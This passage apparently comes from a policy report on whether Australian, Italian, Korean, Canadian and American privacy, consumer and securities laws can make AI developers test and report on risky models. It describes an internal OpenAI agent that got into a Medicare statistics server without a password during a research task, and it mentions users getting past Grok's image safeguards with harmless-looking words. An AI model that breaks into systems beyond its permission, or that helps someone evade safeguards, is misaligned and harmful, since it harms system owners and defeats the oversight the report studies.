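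The department proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing during development and after deployment, and asked how they should apply to general-purpose models. It offered three ways to enact them: amending existing laws one field at a time, passing a framework law, or passing an AI act. Under the first option, existing regulators would have enforced new duties written into the laws they already administer. Australia later adopted a policy that relies on those regulators but adds no new duties.

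The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, argued against the guardrails in an interim report in August 2025. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and worried that poorly designed rules would put some of that gain at risk. In its view, AI often gives people new ways to cause familiar harms, so the government should first find and fix gaps in existing laws, and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It wanted the guardrails paused until that work was finished. The commission also proposed loosening the Privacy Act by letting firms comply by meeting "outcomes based criteria", according to the text reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw (2025).

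The government largely took this advice in its National AI Plan of December 2025. In the chapter *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources argued that Australia's laws were strong and mostly technology-neutral, that regulators already understood their fields, and that businesses would get more certainty. It said the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

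Ed Husic, who had launched the guardrails consultation as industry minister, disagreed. He had said in the Australian Government (2024) announcement that Australians wanted stronger protections on AI, and he continued to argue for a single AI act after losing the ministry in May 2025.

The plan's reasoning holds for harms that existing laws cover. A bank that discriminates against borrowers breaks the same law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. But the plan does little to address the department's own 2024 finding, which concerned how companies build models, before anyone uses them to discriminate or defraud.

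### An institute without powers

The plan assigned those earlier risks to a new AI Safety Institute, which would study them, test models, and advise ministers and regulators. It called them "upstream" risks, meaning risks that come from a model's capabilities and the way a company builds it. Existing regulators would handle "downstream" harms to people when someone uses the model.

The regulators have legal powers, but the plan mentions none for the institute, such as the power to demand an unreleased model, inspect a laboratory or fine a company that refuses to cooperate. According to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*, the institute has since begun testing frontier systems and set up research partnerships with the national science agency, including some on alignment. The institute can do useful work on models that developers share or sell, but it appears to need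 their consent to examine any others.

In July 2026 the government announced five AI safety priorities: a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and rules for automated decisions by government (Fraser, 2026). The duty of care would require AI companies to build safety into their products, according to MLex's *Australian government outlines AI consumer-safety priorities* (2026). None of the five priorities was specifically about dangerous capabilities or models still being tested.

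The same month, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a set of national AI standards. A new Office of AI in his department would coordinate their design (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). The first detailed proposals came in September in the department's consultation paper on large data centres and AI training, *Getting it right* (PM&C, 2026). The paper was mostly about energy, water, skills and local communities, but the proposed conditions for frontier training included safety measures such as incident reporting, according to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026).

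### Privacy law: one penalty, one retreat

In October 2025, Australia's Federal Court imposed the first civil penalty under the Privacy Act, ordering Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million. Hackers had attacked the pathology company's Medlab business in 2022 and taken personal information about more than 223,000 people. The court set A$4.2 million for failing to take reasonable steps to protect the information, A$800,000 for failing to assess the breach promptly and properly, and A$800,000 for notifying the regulator late. The company admitted the contraventions and agreed on the total with the regulator, so the two sides did not have to contest the evidence.

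The penalty is probably a little less than the cost of the 30 million yuan test in the Chinese example, so it would be too small to deter a developer from skipping such a test. But the court was applying an old maximum of A$2.22 million per contravention. Since December 2022 the maximum for a serious breach has been A$50 million or three times the benefit from the breach, whichever is greater. If the court cannot determine the benefit, the maximum is A$50 million or 30% of turnover during the breach period, whichever is greater. A fine of three times the gain deters a company that has at least a one in three chance of being punished. This is a much stronger deterrent than the fine proposed in Japan, which would only equal the gain.

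The sanction condition is therefore fairly easy to meet in Australia. The subject-matter condition is harder to meet, because the Privacy Act protects personal information and would not cover the theft of model weights alone.

Australia has applied its Privacy Act to a foreign AI company. Clearview AI, an American company, had copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. In October 2021 Australia's privacy regulator ruled that Clearview had breached the Act, and ordered it to stop collecting images of people in Australia and to delete within 90 days the ones it had. Clearview argued that the Act did not apply to it. A tribunal found in May 2023 that it did, because the company was carrying on business in Australia, and Clearview dropped its challenge that August.

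The regulator had won but did not enforce the ruling in court. In August 2024 the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that the office would take no further action, noting that Clearview already faced investigations in at least three other jurisdictions and a class action in the United States. The regulator did not announce that Clearview had deleted the photographs, and the company paid no fine in Australia. To obtain a fine, the regulator would have had to start a new case in the Federal Court against a company with no Australian office and then collect the money abroad.

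Kind's decision was reasonable for an office with a limited budget and many other complaints. But a frontier developer with no staff or money in Australia could expect a regulator to weigh its case the same way.

### Consumer law: the price of Copilot

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft in October 2025 over how it added Copilot, its AI assistant, to Microsoft 365 subscriptions. The annual price of a personal plan had risen 45%, from A$109 to A$159. The regulator alleged that Microsoft led about 2.7 million subscribers to believe they had to pay more or cancel, when they could also have kept their old plan without Copilot at the old price. Subscribers saw that option only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised in November and offered refunds.

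The maximum penalties are similar to those in the Privacy Act, so the case could be expensive for Microsoft. But it concerns a hidden price, and the regulator would have had the same case if Microsoft had added a feature without AI, such as a spellchecker. As in Japan, consumer law might also apply to a developer that falsely claimed to have tested a model.

Consumer law has reached foreign companies more successfully than privacy law did with Clearview. In 2016 the Federal Court ordered Valve, the American owner of the games store Steam, to pay A$3 million for misleading customers about refunds, and Valve lost its appeal. Valve had no Australian subsidiary, but it had about 2.2 million Australian accounts and some servers in the country.

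Consumer law also contains a reporting duty that might cover some AI incidents. A supplier of consumer goods must tell the government within two days of learning that someone has died or suffered serious injury or illness through using the goods. Australian consumer law counts software as goods, although a chatbot on a website might be a service. The maximum fine for a company that failed to report has been only A$16,650. The duty also doesn't cover near misses, or a model that the company hasn't supplied to anyone.

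### Online safety: named conduct and compulsory questions

The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, has powers written for specific kinds of online abuse. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of Australian women on a website. The Online Safety Act prohibits posting intimate images without consent, including altered ones, so it applied directly to the deepfakes. Collecting evidence and enforcing orders took longer. Rotondo was living in the Philippines and replied to a removal notice that it meant nothing to him because he was not an Australian resident. Police arrested him on a visit to Australia in October 2023, and the court later imposed a separate A$25,000 fine for contempt.

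The commissioner has also acted against companies that provide AI tools. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company behind several "nudify" services, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. About 100,000 Australians a month were visiting the services, and some users had made sexual images of schoolchildren. The company risked a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Although it also had no local office, it blocked Australians from three of the services in November, without a court case.

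The rules behind that warning include the closest thing in Australian law to a test for dangerous capabilities. Under an online safety standard in force since December 2024, some generative AI services must review and test their models for the risk that people will use them to produce child sexual abuse material or "pro-terror" material. Pro-terror material includes instructions for carrying out a terrorist act, so a chatbot's explanation of how to release a pathogen in a railway station could plausibly qualify.

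The standard is much narrower than a general duty to test frontier models. It covers services that people in Australia can use, so it doesn't apply to internal models. A service whose controls make the risk immaterial falls outside the strictest category, and a large developer will probably argue that its filters do this. A model might also help a skilled biologist with a dangerous experiment without producing anything that looks like terrorist material. Even so, a regulator looking for an existing Australian law to use against an unsafe public chatbot should probably start with this standard.

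In October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to four companion chatbot providers, including Character.AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children from sexual conversations and encouragement to self-harm. Providers that didn't answer could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 then required such services to keep this material away from children.

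A similar notice to Twitter led to a long dispute with its successor, X Corp. In February 2023 eSafety asked Twitter how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. The company left some questions unanswered and gave incomplete or inaccurate answers to others, and in October eSafety issued an infringement notice for A$610,500. X did not pay, so eSafety sued for a penalty. X argued that it did not have to answer questions addressed to Twitter, because Twitter had ceased to exist when it merged into X Corp. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, and the full court dismissed X's appeal in July 2025.

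The amount was tiny for X, and the dispute over whether it had to answer lasted more than two years. But eSafety only had to show that X had not answered properly, not that it had handled any abusive material badly. A similar power to ask a frontier developer which tests it ran before a release would remove much of the difficulty of proof. At present, eSafety can put such questions to online services, but only about online safety.

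### What the cases have in common

| Target | Conduct | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Clinical Labs | Poor data security and slow response to a breach | Court penalty, 2025 | A$5.8 million |
| Clearview AI | Collecting photographs of faces | Order to stop and delete; regulator took no further action | None |
| Microsoft | Allegedly hiding a cheaper plan without Copilot | Court case from 2025; apology and refunds | Regulator sought a penalty |
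| Anthony Rotondo | Posting deepfake pornography | Court penalty, 2025 | A$343,500 |
| "Nudify" provider | Failing to prevent sexual images of children | Formal warning; withdrew from Australia | None |
| X Corp | Failing to answer a regulator's questions properly | Infringement notice, 2023; challenges failed | A$610,500 |

Regulators did best where a statute already described the wrongdoing or let regulators demand an answer. The wording did not have to be very detailed. A duty to take "reasonable steps" was enough to punish Australian Clinical Labs, partly because nobody disputed that a pathology company had to protect patients' records. No Australian statute as clearly requires a developer to test whether its AI models could help someone make biological weapons.

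Clearview, Valve and the nudify provider all operated from abroad, which made enforcement harder but didn't always prevent it. Valve wanted to keep millions of paying customers, while Clearview had little business left in Australia to lose and the nudify provider could leave. A frontier developer that sells subscriptions to Australians is in much the same position as Valve for the product it sells them, but not for its internal models.

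Australian courts are also cautious about controlling what companies do overseas. In May 2024 the Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users worldwide. The judge doubted that foreign courts would enforce such an order. An order to confine a model in a Californian data centre would probably meet the same objection.

### A break-in by a model nobody could buy

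On 19 June 2026, between about four and five in the morning, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with data on Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been asked to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from another health agency, it found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server without a password, and retrieved public and non-public data.

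OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Government staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

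OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords. Albanese said the direct implications were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

None of the reporting duties in the older laws covers what OpenAI failed to do. The Privacy Act requires an organisation to report serious breaches of personal information that it holds. Australia's critical infrastructure law requires operators of vital systems to report cyber incidents that affect those systems. Both duties fall on the organisation that suffers the intrusion, which here was a government agency. OpenAI's agent was the intruder and, as far as anyone knows, took no personal information.

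The older laws did not clearly require OpenAI to confine the agent either. The agent was not a consumer product or an online service for Australians. Work safety law comes closer because it requires businesses to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that their work does not put other people's health and safety at risk. Authorities can prosecute before anyone is hurt, which might be useful against a developer testing dangerous models in Sydney. But this would be a new use of the law, and a developer in San Francisco could argue that it did not apply.

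Existing law gives much better support to one frontier duty, the protection of whistleblowers. Australian company law protects employees who tell the corporate regulator about conduct that represents a danger to the public, and a company that retaliates can face heavy penalties. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered the coal company TerraCom to pay A$7.5 million for its treatment of a whistleblower. An engineer in OpenAI's Australian business who reported a dangerous model might well be protected. It is less clear that the law would help a colleague in California, where most of the people who know about such dangers work.

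### The government changes its mind

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate, although it called the company's later engagement constructive. The department reasoned that competition pushes developers to build more capable systems quickly, so regulation should give them equally strong incentives to be safe, with "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". This argument is close to the 2024 case for guardrails, but now has a real incident to support it.

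The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. Officials are to consider mandatory reporting with time limits, including for misaligned behaviour, but the recommendations create no duty by themselves, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The review also recommended encouraging frontier companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, partly "to maximise leverage" over them. Officials evidently recognised that a company with no presence in the country is much harder to influence.

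On the same day, ministers announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would assess the models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that developers would also have to assess risks, secure their systems during development and deployment, and publish safety frameworks.

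These proposals would cover most of the seven frontier duties and back the institute's tests with legal force for the first time. The review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model, because existing rules on when a company is criminally at fault may not fit an agent that acts on its own. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law.

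Much depends on which companies the new law covers. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Albanese said the safeguards would apply to AI companies operating in Australia. OpenAI operates there, so a well-drafted law could require it to report what its internal agents do to Australian computers, wherever the agents run. A developer without Australian customers or offices might fall outside the law even if its agent broke into the same website. Conditions on AI training in Australian data centres would be easier to enforce, since the government could withhold permission, but they would not affect training elsewhere.

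The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models. The size of the penalties is unknown. Neely expects the government to legislate the standards in early 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government has not set a date for introducing the legislation. Until parliament passes it, a developer whose agent breaks into an Australian website will have no clear duty to tell anyone.

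## What have privacy and consumer authorities in other countries punished AI developers for?

Privacy and consumer authorities outside the four countries examined so far have punished AI developers mainly for mishandling personal data, reporting a leak late and making false claims about their products. None appears to have punished a frontier developer for skipping a test for dangerous capabilities, but in a few cases authorities came close to enforcing a safety duty.

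### Italy's fine on OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have revealed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press. Ten days after the leak it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The service returned about a month later, once OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training and begun asking users' ages.

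The fine came much later. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) divided the total of €15 million into three amounts:

- **€9 million for the way OpenAI launched ChatGPT.** The company could not show that it had settled on a legal basis for training on personal data before it started. It had not properly informed the people whose data it used, many of whom had never opened ChatGPT, and it had no system for checking users' ages.
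- **€5.68 million for disobeying an order.** The Garante had told OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media and to agree the content with the authority first. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview and some advertisements without doing so.
- **€320,000 for not reporting the leak to the Garante.** OpenAI had reported it to another authority, which had no jurisdiction at the time.

The missing age checks come closest to a safety failing, because the Garante worried that children would get unsuitable answers. The rest of the decision concerned OpenAI's handling of data and its failure to follow an instruction, which accounted for more than a third of the fine. As in Australia's case against X Corp, this failure was easier to prove than carelessness in building the product.

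OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation and had not planned to run a major consumer service. The Garante answered that a company must comply before it starts processing personal data, whether or not the product succeeds. A duty to test models before release would need the same principle, but the Garante could apply it only to personal data.

The €15 million fine was about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, and the law allowed up to 4% for the gravest violations. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. But Italian revenue is a poor measure of what the company gained. The Garante found that the violations had given OpenAI a competitive advantage, and ChatGPT's early lead was surely worth far more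 than the fine.

### How the fine disappeared

A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), rests on the European Union's "one-stop shop", under which a single lead authority supervises a company's cross-border data processing. The lead is normally the authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment. The Garante sent OpenAI its charges on 26 January 2024, less than three weeks before the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's main European establishment.

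The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before the Irish authority became the lead authority. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has reached a final decision. The Garante had opened its case lawfully but should have passed it to Ireland, as some other authorities had done with their cases.

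The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. An article for the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) argued that the Garante's findings were hard to contest on the merits, although its author had doubted that the fine was proportionate. A single lead authority spares a company from dealing with up to 27 national authorities with different views. But under the ruling, a foreign developer can also change its regulator mid-case by setting up an office.

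Moving to Ireland can delay payment for years, because Irish courts must confirm the regulator's fines before companies have to pay them. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and companies have paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5%. They may eventually pay much of the rest, but a fine they can put off for a decade deters them less than its size suggests.

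The temporary ban of March 2023 achieved more than the fine. OpenAI changed its practices within weeks of the ban, whereas the fine came 19 months later and did not stand. National authorities keep this emergency power even when another country's authority is the lead authority. But like a suspension in China, it works only against a publicly available service.

The Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in April 2025. Two years earlier, it had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children. It fined Luka on much the same grounds as OpenAI: no adequate legal basis, a poor privacy notice and no effective age checks, although Luka said it excluded minors. The fine did not depend on how the chatbot answers lonely or suicidal users, though that is also an important safety question.

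### Reporting duties that need a data leak

The ChatGPT bug also exposed the data of 687 subscribers in South Korea. OpenAI did not report the leak to the Korean authority within the required 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission ruling in an investigation into OpenAI*. In July 2023 the authority fined the company 3.6 million won, or about US$3,000. It also recommended that OpenAI prevent another leak and cooperate with future monitoring, according to Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI* (2023).

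The Korean authority found it hard to blame the leak on negligent security (Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*). It still fined OpenAI for breaching its duty to report, which did not depend on fault. An incident-reporting duty for frontier AI ought to work the same way. Authorities want to hear about accidents that a careful company could not have prevented, and to hear before anyone has worked out the cause.

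The amounts were too small to matter to OpenAI. The Korean fine was about $4 for each affected subscriber. Italy's was about €727 for each of the 440 Italians whose data the bug might have exposed, but the total was less than a tenth of the cost of the 30 million yuan test in the Chinese example. A company that expected bad publicity from a report might well prefer paying either fine to reporting.

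Both authorities could enforce incident reporting only because the bug had exposed personal data. If it had exposed OpenAI's model weights instead, neither privacy law would have required a report. Neither law would require one if a model deceived its testers or gave one of them working instructions for a pathogen.

### Grok and the limits of privacy law

In late December 2025 xAI added a button that let users of X edit other people's pictures with Grok. Users soon found they could use harmless-looking words such as "floss" to get past its safeguards and produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images in 11 days. By mid-February 2026 the European Commission and authorities in eight countries were investigating, according to Security Affairs' *Irish regulator probes X after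 Grok allegedly generated sexual images of children*.

Canada's privacy commissioner reached the most detailed conclusions in June. X and xAI argued that users were responsible for the images because they had typed the requests. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as a business. An image of an identifiable person is personal information even if the scene is fake, so the companies needed that person's express consent. They had no process for getting it. The Chinese court that convicted the makers of an obscene image service had reasoned similarly about who controlled the output.

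The commissioner also faulted the companies for assessing the risks too late. They did not finish the privacy impact assessment for Grok's image tool until March 2026, eight months after its launch, and the assessment "did not accurately reflect" the risks, according to a law firm article on Mondaq. Of all the findings in the privacy cases, this one comes closest to saying that a developer skipped a safety test.

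But the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, had no power to fine the companies or order them to do anything, so their breach of privacy law brought no penalty. He recommended that they suspend the tool until the safeguards were ready. The companies did not agree, and Dufresne acknowledged that he had no way to make them, according to insauga's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. The companies did add safeguards, and they promised quarterly reports and independent audits until the problem is solved. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) welcomed these commitments but asked for the power to issue orders and fines.

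Ireland has the penalties that Canada lacks. In February, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X over Grok's images. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's data, built data protection into the product and carried out an impact assessment, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC launches probe into X's Grok images*. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover for processing data without a lawful basis, and 2% for breaching either of the other two duties. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), began examining the "technical design choices" and safeguards in Grok, but had not decided whether anyone had broken the law. Neither regulator appears to have announced a fine over the images since.

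European law requires the impact assessment before a company starts any data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A regulator can punish a company for skipping the assessment even if no one has been harmed, so the duty meets the trigger condition. But it fails on subject matter for the most serious frontier risks, because they need not involve anyone's personal data.

Regulators can also get results by asking. In November 2026, X stopped training its models on information its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. The Irish authority had requested the change, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. By mid-January, X had not answered the Japanese government's request about Grok. X may have responded differently because the Irish regulator can impose very large fines and the Japanese government could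 not, but the requests also concerned different things.

### Deception under American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency in the United States. It enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy statement the agency adopted in 1983, it has to establish these elements to prove deception:

1. The company said something, or left something out, in a way that is likely to mislead consumers.
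2. Consumers who acted reasonably in the circumstances would be misled.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

Section 5 is unusually flexible for an older law because the agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone has lost money yet.

DoNotPay, for example, sold subscriptions to what it called a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, paid $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. In 2025 the agency settled with Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was 53% accurate on ordinary text, barely better than chance.

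In both cases the agency acted against inadequate testing only because the company had made claims that needed proper tests to support them. If DoNotPay had told customers that nobody had checked its legal work, the FTC would have had a much weaker case.

The penalties are also weaker than they first appear. The FTC usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first breach of section 5. Instead, it obtains an order telling the company to stop, and a company that violates the order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. But a developer that is not already under an order risks little beyond refunds, legal costs and embarrassment for a first breach.

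The FTC briefly tried a broader theory against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. One feature produced detailed customer reviews from very little input, so users could post reviews of products they had never tried. The agency argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive, so it did not have to show that Rytr had lied to its own customers. In 2024 the company accepted an order banning the feature.

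On 22 December 2025, the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside. *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first result of a White House instruction to review the agency's past orders on AI. If the order had survived, regulators might have cited it against developers that supply other dangerous tools. The theory behind the order was open to objection, since almost any writing tool can produce a fake review. Without that theory, the FTC can act mostly on what developers say about their products.

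### What Character.AI's victims can recover

Injured people can sue even when a developer has promised nothing. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that most of her claims could proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. Other families also sued, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the cases on undisclosed terms.

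The lawsuits probably made the product safer, but only after children had died. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Legislators and regulators were also pressing the company, so the change was not due to the lawsuits alone.

The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, but the sale still needed court approval, the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

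In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders and the costs of the proceedings usually come first. People with injury claims share what is left with other ordinary creditors, unless insurance covers their claims. Suppose families who had not settled won a total of $100 million. Even if they received all the proceeds of a $32 million sale, they would get 32 cents per dollar awarded. This is the problem in Shavell's model, where a company cannot pay for more harm than its assets cover.

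A rich co-defendant can pay damages that a small developer can't. Families who sued Google as well as Character.AI had a much better chance of being paid, but that depended on Google's close ties to the start-up, and many small developers have no such partner. The harm in these cases, though terrible, was also on a scale that courts are used to handling, with known victims and saved conversations. A pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice would have far more victims and probably leave much less evidence.

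### Can a developer be punished for breaking its own safety promises?

Frontier developers publish a lot about safety, so deception law might apply to failures that no AI rule covers. Privacy policies are a good precedent. For years no general federal law required American websites to have one, but the FTC still took action against companies that broke the ones they published.

Suppose a developer states on its website that, before each model is released, outside experts test whether it can help with biological weapons. The developer then falls behind schedule and releases a model without the test. Anyone who reads the website would think that the test took place.

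An authority would then have to show that the statement mattered to buyers. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health and safety are material. The developer could reply that people subscribe to a chatbot for help with emails and homework, and that hardly any have read its safety pages. A hospital or bank that asked about testing before signing a contract would be a better witness for the authority. As under Japan's law on misleading claims, the authority's argument is weakest for a technical document that the developer never used in its marketing.

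Finally, the authority would have to prove that the statement was false. The developer may be the only one who knows it skipped the test, but the FTC can demand answers from companies without suspecting them of a violation. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. It could use the same power to ask about tests for weapons risks.

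What an authority has to prove depends a lot on how the company worded its statement. A statement about present practice is false as soon as the practice stops. If the company made a promise about the future, the authority may also have to show that the company never really intended to keep it or had no reasonable basis for making it. The table applies this distinction to four typical statements.

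| Statement | What would make it false | Prospects of a case |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Nothing definite | Very poor |
| "We will hire an outside auditor by 31 December" | No auditor by that date, and no real plan to hire one | Fair |
| "We test every model for dangerous capabilities" | One release without the test | Good |
| "Independent experts tested this model" | No independent expert did | Good |

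No authority appears to have brought such a case over a frontier developer's promises about dangerous capabilities. The closest actions concern children. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 under the state's consumer law, accusing the company of presenting a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. Parents could see the marketing and the injuries in that case, but outsiders would see nothing comparable if a developer skipped a test for weapons-related capabilities.

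### The voluntary commitments of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the companies' joint commitment a step towards self-regulation that was positive in many ways but left questions open.

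The companies made these commitments in public. An executive order of 2 June had led to an earlier federal scheme, a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, but in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others were still asking the president to publish it. A developer could break a promise made under a confidential framework without deceiving any customer, because customers never saw the promise.

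Some of the accord's commitments are now specific enough to check. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If one of them falsely told customers in January that it had an auditor, the FTC would have a straightforward case. The promise of good internal controls is much harder to test, at least until the minimum standards arrive at the end of January 2027. A company that hired an auditor would also have kept that promise even if the auditor's report was damning.

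Proving that customers relied on the accord would be hard, because the companies made their promises to the government at a White House ceremony, not in an advertisement. They would face more legal risk if they repeated the promises in sales material or in contracts with business customers.

The FTC may also be reluctant to sue. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The FTC (2026) told the Senate that it is often "the tip of the spear" for the administration's "pro-consumer, pro-innovation priorities". An agency with that view of its job might still pursue a blatant lie, but it would probably not stretch deception law to cover a vague promise. State attorneys general can enforce similar state laws without the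 White House's approval, so they are more likely to bring the first case.

### Safety statements to investors

Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, which makes securities law relevant, and violating that law can be much more expensive for a company than violating section 5. An American company that offers shares must file a registration statement describing its business and its risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses if, when the statement took effect, it contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it left out a material fact. They don't have to prove the company meant to mislead them.

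Anthropic filed its documents on 26 October 2026 and amended them on 10 November. In the amended filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, and that it based this on its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that the company's models were already improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

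That difference does not show that the filing is false. Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, and interpreting the evidence is partly a matter of judgment. But the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the company does not really hold it, or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would want to know. METR's work shows how an outside evaluator could supply evidence that investors would never find themselves.

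Authorities have punished false safety statements in other industries. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. In 2023 the Brazilian mining company Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million over its statements about the safety of its dams, one of which had collapsed and killed 270 people. These cases are better precedents for a frontier developer than the FTC's "robot lawyer" case, because they concern technical safety and mass death.

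The SEC brought both cases after the disasters, although the law allowed it to act against a false statement earlier. Investors can recover money under section 11 only after they have lost some, so a developer that hides a skipped test may face no claim while its share price stays high.

If a developer sold $20 billion of shares after falsely stating that it tests every model, and the price fell 15% when investors learned the truth, those investors could claim up to $3 billion. The skipped test would have cost 30 million yuan, or about $4.2 million, so a 0.14% chance of paying that claim would be enough to deter a company that wanted only to save that money. If skipping the test also gave the company a lead worth 2 billion yuan, or about $280 million, the chance would have to be about 9%.

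Securities law therefore meets the sanction condition more easily than most of the older laws, but it protects investors, not the people a model might kill. If a developer told investors that it had stopped testing for biological weapons because the tests were slow, those who bought shares anyway would have no claim.

### Does this reward vague promises and silence?

Punishing broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer takes a legal risk by saying "we test every model with outside experts" but almost none by saying "safety is at the heart of what we do." xAI could release Grok 4 without a system card and face no legal risk from false statements in one. Lawyers may therefore advise the more careful developers to delete the commitments that outsiders can check.

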